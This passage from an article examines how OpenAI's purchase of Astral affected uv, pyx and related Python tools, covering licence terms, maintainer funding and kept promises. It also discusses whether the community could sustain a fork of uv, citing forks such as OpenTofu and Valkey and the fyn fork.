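Neither company appears to have published a closing date for the hosted service or the notice that customers received. The best public evidence is a competitor's sales page, Cloudsmith's *pyx Registry Alternative for uv & Python*, last updated on 1 September. In it, Cloudsmith described the service as still closing, told pyx customers that they needed another registry, and offered to help them move. Cloudsmith had an obvious interest in making the move sound urgent, but its account agrees with what Marsh said in June.

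According to Cloudsmith, customers have to create a new registry, publish their private packages there and change the address their computers install them from. They can keep using uv, which works with any registry that follows the usual standard, but they lose the ready-made GPU packages unless the new registry also has them.

Marsh had promised that the team would release its GPU work as open source and make all the packages it had built freely available, which had been hard to justify when Astral needed to earn money from them. It is unclear whether the team had done either by early December. uv gained support for a newer version of CUDA in July, but that helps it choose between PyTorch's own builds and is not a release of the pyx collection.

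Astral made its strongest promise about its tools in the announcement that introduced pyx, saying they would remain "free, open source, and permissively licensed — forever". Neither company repeated the word "forever" in March 2026. Paid services such as pyx were supposed to fund the tools. Without them, the tools depend on OpenAI's willingness to pay the team's salaries. As long as OpenAI wants the tools, this is probably more secure than relying on a young product with a few customers, but Astral no longer has its own income to fall back on.

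### Licences, contributions and data

uv's licence has not changed. Its page on PyPI in November 2025 and the version that Marsh's team published with uv 0.12.6 in August 2026 have the same terms. Both let people choose between two licences, and both put outside contributions under the same two licences "without any additional terms or conditions". Contributors therefore do not have to hand their copyright to OpenAI. In October, the Astral home page still described the tools as open source and permissively licensed.

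These terms would not stop OpenAI from using the code in a closed product, but they show that in its first months of ownership it had not asked contributors for more rights, a step companies sometimes take before changing a licence.

There is also no sign that uv has begun to report its users' activity to OpenAI. It does send some technical details to PyPI, as it did before the sale. When Astral published uv 0.12.6, for example, PyPI publicly recorded that an automated service had uploaded it with uv 0.12.5 from a machine running Ubuntu 24.04.

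### Money for other maintainers

Before the acquisition, Astral ran a fund that paid maintainers of other open-source projects. It chose projects that accepted money through GitHub's sponsorship system and excluded those its own staff maintained. Astral paid for anything it needed as a business, such as extra features or support from a maintainer, outside the fund. After a year, it published an itemised list of the fund's payments and planned to increase the budget.

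OpenAI appears to have continued this. In June 2026 it reportedly committed more than $160,000 to open-source maintainers. Divided among 40 projects, that would be about $4,000 each, which would help a volunteer but is far less than a salary. It counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, since neither company had promised the money in its March announcement.

OpenAI's larger *Codex open source fund* is a separate programme. The $1 million fund gives projects up to $25,000 each in credits for OpenAI's models. Maintainers can use the credits to run Codex but not to cover living expenses, and the programme also brings OpenAI new users.

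### The promises so far

The table includes the promises from March and the plans Marsh described in June. The dates, all in 2026, are those of the latest evidence.

| Promise or plan | What the record shows | Checked to |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supporting the open-source tools | uv releases kept their earlier pace, and Ruff and ty both had major releases | 4 September for uv, 23 July for Ruff, 1 December for ty |
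| Keep building in the open | Astral still publishes code, release notes and experimental features | 1 December |
| Keep the tools open source | uv had the same licences and contribution terms as before the deal | August for uv's terms, October for Astral's home page |
| Release a stable ty in 2026 | Done | 1 December |
| Ship long-requested features in uv | At least one old request arrived, but it is unclear whether locked tool installs did | 4 September |
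| Wind down the hosted version of pyx | Under way, with no public closing date | 1 September |
| Release pyx's GPU work freely | Unconfirmed | Early December |
| Explore deeper integration with Codex | No public documentation of any | Early December |
| Possibly release more open source in a year than Astral would have alone | Too early to judge until about May 2027 | Early December |

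## Whether the community could carry on with a fork

Many Python programmers objected to the sale as soon as OpenAI announced it. Others replied that the code is open, so if OpenAI neglects or spoils the tools, someone else can copy the code and continue developing it as a fork. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of fork. A hard fork is developed separately and often competes with the original, while a social fork is a copy that a programmer makes on GitHub to propose a change. Only a hard fork would protect uv's users if OpenAI neglected or spoiled the tool.

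### Objections and replies

Some people objected to relying on companies at all. In the Python forum discussion *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, one participant questioned the wisdom of letting Python depend on tools whose makers "can just be bought". Others replied that volunteer projects are fragile too, since many important ones would close if a single exhausted maintainer gave up. Microsoft had once paid for work to make Python faster and then stopped, and one participant thought Python's users should accept such help without getting angry when it ends. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Can you trust uv long-term?* calls refusing all venture-funded tools a coherent position, but points out that almost no modern programming tools would pass that test.

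ibraheemdev's Hacker News thread included a proposal for avoiding the problem. A maintainer in Korea, whose own project has public funding from Europe, argued that startups leave their users to bear the cost when the founders sell or the money runs out. The maintainer would rather see projects build a community first and then apply for public money, but admitted that this is slower and that Korea has no comparable funds. In the same thread, an Astral employee denied the claim that the company had burned through its investors' money.

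Another worry was that OpenAI would gradually steer the tools towards Codex. "Once you're acquired you have to do what the boss says," one commenter wrote. Someone replied that the engineers could leave and take the community with them, as happened when Hudson, an automated testing tool, became Jenkins. Another commenter thought the sale might help, because Astral no longer had to satisfy investors who wanted a return. bitecode.dev's *OpenAI bought Astral, will I keep using uv?* argued that OpenAI would gain more by keeping uv good and using it to sell other things than by spoiling it for a little money. Releases have been steady since May, which fits the optimistic view so far.

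Good releases cannot reassure people who distrust OpenAI itself. One commenter could imagine OpenAI suddenly disappearing, whereas Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has existed since 1975. A forum participant thought OpenAI's links with the US defence department could be a problem for European users. Willison's article was also discussed on the site Lobsters by a programmer who had written much of Ruff's fuzzing code, which tests Ruff with large amounts of generated input. The programmer found OpenAI "repulsive" but was still happy that the code had helped people.

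Most replies to this group appealed to trust in Astral's staff. According to one participant, Marsh had promised on the chat service Discord that there would be "No AI Slop on my watch". Such a promise gives users some assurance, but only while Marsh and the team stay.

### Whether OpenAI's purchase shows that forking would fail

Armin Ronacher built Rye, an earlier Python project manager, and handed it to Astral in February 2024. That August, in *Rye and uv*, Ronacher (2024) discussed the risk that a venture-funded company would fail or change uv's licence. Having seen the code, he called uv "very forkable and maintainable", and he believed that even in the worst case Python's users would be better off than before uv existed.

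In the same article, Ronacher urged Python's community to rally around one tool and stop recommending so many others. If everyone had followed this advice, uv's users would have had fewer alternatives to switch to. He also gave his opinion of the code only six months after uv's release, and Astral has added a great deal to the code since.

Astral's Douglas Creager relied on the same idea when the sale was announced. In the comment Willison quoted, he described the worst case as "fork and move on" rather than "software disappears forever".

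A participant on Python's forum argued that if forking were a real alternative, OpenAI would have forked the tools instead of buying the company.

OpenAI would not have gained Astral's engineers or control of uv's next version by forking uv, so the purchase doesn't show that others couldn't keep uv working. Keeping it working is a smaller job than inventing new tools or improving Codex.

The participant still had a point, since a fork would lack the leadership and judgment that OpenAI paid for. A Hacker News commenter argued that leading a project and choosing what to build are at least as hard as writing the code, and cited Python's many abandoned packaging tools as proof. A new team could copy Astral's solver in a minute, but it would have to decide which of uv's thousands of open requests to accept.

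### How many people could maintain it

Soon after the announcement, a forum participant tried to count the people who might run a fork. GitHub listed 536 contributors to uv, but many had made only one change, and some had never changed the Rust code. Fifty-seven accounts had made five or more commits. Two were bots, one was Claude and nine belonged to people publicly listed as Astral staff, which left 45 other accounts.

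The participant called 45 a generous upper limit. GitHub shows only the members of an organisation who choose to be listed, and Astral had about 23 employees. If all of them were among the 57, the number of outsiders would fall to 31. Five commits in two years is also a low threshold, especially if some of the commits only corrected documentation.

Few of these people would have much time for a fork. If one in ten of the 45 joined and gave it four hours a week, the fork would have about 18 hours of work a week, roughly half a full-time job, while uv's GitHub project receives about 17 new items a day. When a forum user asked a supporter of forking whether they would maintain uv, the supporter replied that they had made a copy but still had to work out how to build it.

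However, a fork can also attract maintainers who never contributed to the original project. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computing services, had only two regular contributors from outside its owner, HashiCorp, in the year before HashiCorp changed its licence, and they made 13 commits between them. By the forum's method, a fork would have had two candidates to maintain it. In its first year, the fork attracted 31 people who made at least five commits each, and Foster found that none of them had contributed to Terraform before.

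Most of those 31 worked for companies with a reason to keep Terraform open. The number of people employers would pay to work on a fork is therefore a better guide to its chances than the number who have already contributed, but nobody can know the first number in advance.

### What coding agents change

Coding agents make the programming much less work, as Bun's rewrite showed. A new maintainer could have an agent explain the solver, copy a security fix from OpenAI's version or add support for the next Python release. Somebody would still have to decide whether the agent's changes were right.

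Agents could also make the original tools harder to fork. One commenter in the Lobsters discussion feared that a team inside an AI company would produce so much code with agents that outsiders could maintain it only by paying for agents too, perhaps from OpenAI. Another replied that agents are good at removing duplicate code if the project has thorough tests. Astral's engineers were already using agents before the sale, so this risk would not be entirely new.

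Coding agents may also mean that fewer people need a shared fork. Suppose ten companies want the same fault in uv fixed. In the past, they had good reason to fund one public version, because each would have struggled to maintain its own. Now each company might have an agent patch a private copy in an afternoon, and nobody else would benefit from the fix. A Hacker News commenter thought this was already happening, with developers adapting tools for themselves and almost never contributing the changes.

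A fork that only keeps uv usable would be far easier to run than one that competes with OpenAI. According to bitecode.dev, people could use uv for another five years with little or no modification. That may be optimistic, because uv would need updates for new Python versions and packaging standards, and prompt fixes for security flaws. But one forum participant wanted only security fixes and had already been using an old version for months.

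### Forks of other projects

Three recent forks, each of which followed a licence change, show that outsiders can take over widely used software. Elasticsearch searches large collections of text, and Redis stores data in memory so that programs can retrieve it quickly. The contributor counts come from *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster and Foster, 2026).

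| Original and licence change | Fork and launch | Main backers | Regular contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, 3 February 2021 | OpenSearch, 12 April 2021 | Amazon; under the Linux Foundation since September 2024 | 46 in the year to September 2024, 40 of them from Amazon |
| Terraform, 10 August 2023 | OpenTofu, 5 September 2023 | Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, under the Linux Foundation | 31 in the year to September 2024 |
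| Redis, 20 March 2024 | Valkey, 28 March 2024 | Amazon, Google, Huawei, Ericsson and others, under the Linux Foundation | 52 in the year to March 2025 |

A regular contributor is someone who made at least ten commits to OpenSearch or five to the other two. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects so that no single company owns them.

Valkey, a fork of Redis, had the easiest start. In the year before the licence change, people from other companies made 54% of the commits to Redis, while Redis's own employees made 28%. After the change, all the regular outside contributors stopped working on Redis. Of Valkey's 52 contributors, 22 had worked on Redis before, so the fork began with people who knew the code.

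OpenTofu's developers had to learn the code from scratch. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision, but OpenTofu's regular contributors came from only 11 organisations. Three of these, Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, wrote about 80% of the added lines. If Python companies promise to support a fork of uv, far fewer will probably assign engineers to it.

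These companies had money at stake. Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a service, and the new licence was meant to restrict that kind of business. On Lobsters, a participant pointed out that "nobody makes money off uv", so the big cloud companies have less reason to pay for a fork. Another expected businesses that rely on uv to pay for one if OpenAI broke uv. Both could be right, because thousands of companies would lose time and money if uv broke, but each could wait for another to pay for the repair.

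Forks like these are also the exception. By November 2024, Foster had counted about 18 projects whose owners had replaced an open-source licence with a more restrictive one since 2018. Only five had led to lasting hard forks, and those followed decisions by three companies. No such fork followed when MongoDB, a widely used database, changed its licence in 2018. *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (2025) gives the error-tracking service Sentry as another example. Some projects may have avoided a fork because their users could accept the new terms.

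### Forks without a licence change

OpenAI is not known to have changed the licence of any of Astral's tools, but it could do so for future versions, even though outside contributors keep their copyright. Redis also had a permissive licence, and its owner wrote in 2018 that the project would always keep it, but later replaced it. Astral's similar promise of "forever" would be no harder to break.

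Users may fork a project even if its licence hasn't changed, as happened with Puppet, a tool for managing large numbers of computers. Its owner, Perforce, kept the licence but made development and releases private, and users responded by creating OpenVox. Foster also describes how Bitnami's ready-to-run software packages, once free, went behind a paywall after Broadcom bought Bitnami's parent company, VMware. OpenAI could do something similar with Astral's prebuilt copies of Python. The code would stay open, but anyone who wanted a free copy would have to build it themselves.

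A fork has a much harder time if the original stays open and active. Libav split from FFmpeg, a set of tools for processing video, in 2011 after a disagreement among the developers. Libav's last release was in 2018, while FFmpeg is still active. On Lobsters, one person cited Libav as a failed fork, and another replied that the case was different because FFmpeg had remained available on the same terms. uv also remains available on the same terms today, so anyone who forks it for fear of what OpenAI might do has to compete with a free original that a full-time team is still improving.

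The danger for uv's users is therefore slow neglect. A licence change happens on a particular day, so everyone who objects can organise around it. During a gradual decline, users would leave at different times, and there might never be enough of them wanting a fork at once. A participant in the *OpenAI to acquire Astral* discussion saw no need to fork yet, because Astral was putting in far more paid time than any fork could, but worried about the whole team being moved elsewhere.

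### The forks of uv so far

At least one public fork of uv is intended as a separate product. A programmer using the name duriantaco created fyn on 23 March 2026, four days after the announcement. It adds features that uv lacked, including a cache size limit and short names for frequently used commands. It also stops sending PyPI the technical details about the user's computer that uv has long sent, which the project describes as removing telemetry.

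fyn is small. By mid-April it had 304 stars on GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, or about one for every 270 that uv had. PyPI (2026) dates version 0.10.13 to 28 March and 0.10.14 to 31 March. Releases then slowed sharply, and the latest version found, 0.10.17, is only three numbers further on. It came out around the start of September or later, by which time Astral had made more than 40 releases of uv since the announcement.

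According to fyn's early documentation, people could switch freely between uv and fyn on the same project. By June, the documentation included instructions to rename the lockfile and the uv settings in the project file. Both changes are quick for one person, but a team would have to make them everywhere at the same time. Work on fyn had continued, with 171 commits since March, though some of those may have come from uv.

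Even fyn's release process depends on uv, since an automated service used uv 0.12.9 to upload fyn 0.10.17 to PyPI. That version of uv included the fix for a possible memory fault in reading wheels. It is unclear whether fyn has adopted the fix, so anyone considering the fork would need to check.

Another programmer's fork kept the name uv and published its own installers for Windows, macOS and Linux in the spring. No foundation or large company appears to support either fork. The two forks show that one person can copy, change and distribute uv, as Ronacher predicted, but not that a fork could serve uv's millions of users.

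GitHub's fork count makes the movement look much larger. uv had 2,659 forks on 10 March, according to ecosyste.ms, and 2,904 in early April. Most are probably social forks, because outside contributors normally make one before proposing a change. Some of the 245 new forks may belong to people worried about OpenAI, but copying a project takes a few seconds and doesn't commit anyone to maintaining it.

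### Which parts of a project depend on uv

People who want to leave uv don't need a fork if another tool can read their projects. Python's developers agree on common formats through documents called PEPs (Python Enhancement Proposals), and uv uses many of these formats. Suppose the owner of the rainfall chart moves the code for reading the gauge into a package called `gaugetools`, kept in a neighbouring folder. The project file, `pyproject.toml`, might be:

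```toml
[project]
name = "rainfall"
version = "0.1.0"
requires-python = ">=3.12"
dependencies = ["matplotlib", "gaugetools"]

[dependency-groups]
dev = ["pytest", "ruff"]

[tool.uv.sources]
gaugetools = { path = "../gaugetools", editable = true }
```

| Part | What it tells the tool | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| `[project]` | The project's name, its Python version and the packages it needs | Any tool that follows the standard, including pip, Hatch, Poetry and PDM |
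| `[dependency-groups]` | Extra packages for people working on the code | Any tool that follows the newer standard, including recent versions of pip |
| `[tool.uv.sources]` | Where to find `gaugetools`, and to use the live copy so that edits take effect at once | uv only |

pip would ignore the last part and look for `gaugetools` on PyPI. If no such package existed, the installation would fail. If a stranger had registered the name, pip would install the stranger's code.

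The owner can avoid this by having uv write out the full list of packages before leaving:

```bash
uv export --no-hashes -o requirements.txt
python -m venv env
env/bin/pip install -r requirements.txt
```

These commands for macOS or Linux keep the versions from the lockfile and point pip to `gaugetools`. The project then works without uv, as long as the computer already has a suitable Python.

One participant in the forum discussion already keeps nearly all uv-specific settings out of their project files. `uv run` still works in almost all of those projects because it installs the `dev` group automatically. Other participants wanted a standard version of `tool.uv.sources`, which would remove the largest difference in the example above.

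### Shared lockfiles and scripts

uv's lockfile is its own format, but PEP 751 defines a standard one called `pylock.toml`. uv can export a project's lockfile to it. In March 2026, pip could create such a file but not yet install from one, according to a pip contributor on the forum, who said that work on installing was under way. Once several tools can do both, a team could change installers without having to choose every package version again.

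Short scripts are easier to move. The comment that lists Matplotlib at the top of the rainfall program follows PEP 723, so both Hatch and uv can read it. uv again goes further than the standard by letting the script use a live copy of a package from a neighbouring folder. In March, a Hatch contributor planned to add this feature to Hatch during the year.

### Whether other tools can catch up

Hatch, Poetry and PDM can all manage a project's packages and environments, so they can be useful to someone leaving uv without copying all of its features. Competition from uv has also led to improvements in other tools. pip can now ignore packages published after a chosen date, as uv can, and Hatch now supports workspaces, which let several related packages share one project.

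The pip contributor was working on a better solver and expected a new way of filtering version numbers to be more than ten times faster in complicated cases. These are plans, and a few volunteers may take years to do what Astral's paid team did in months.

pip can't simply borrow uv's Rust code. It comes with Python and has to work from one file on every kind of computer, whereas compiled Rust needs a different file for each. Hatch, Poetry and PDM do not have this restriction and could include parts of uv. Someone would first have to turn those parts into something a Python program can load. This would be a fork in miniature, with a few people maintaining a solver instead of an entire product.

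The supply of prebuilt Pythons may be the hardest part to replace. The core developer trying to move that work into the main Python project had reviewed all of Astral's changes by the end of January and was waiting for Astral to submit them. In March, the developer was about to publish a PEP and planned to work next on portable builds that people could download from python.org. Any installer, including a fork of uv, could then use those builds without relying on OpenAI.
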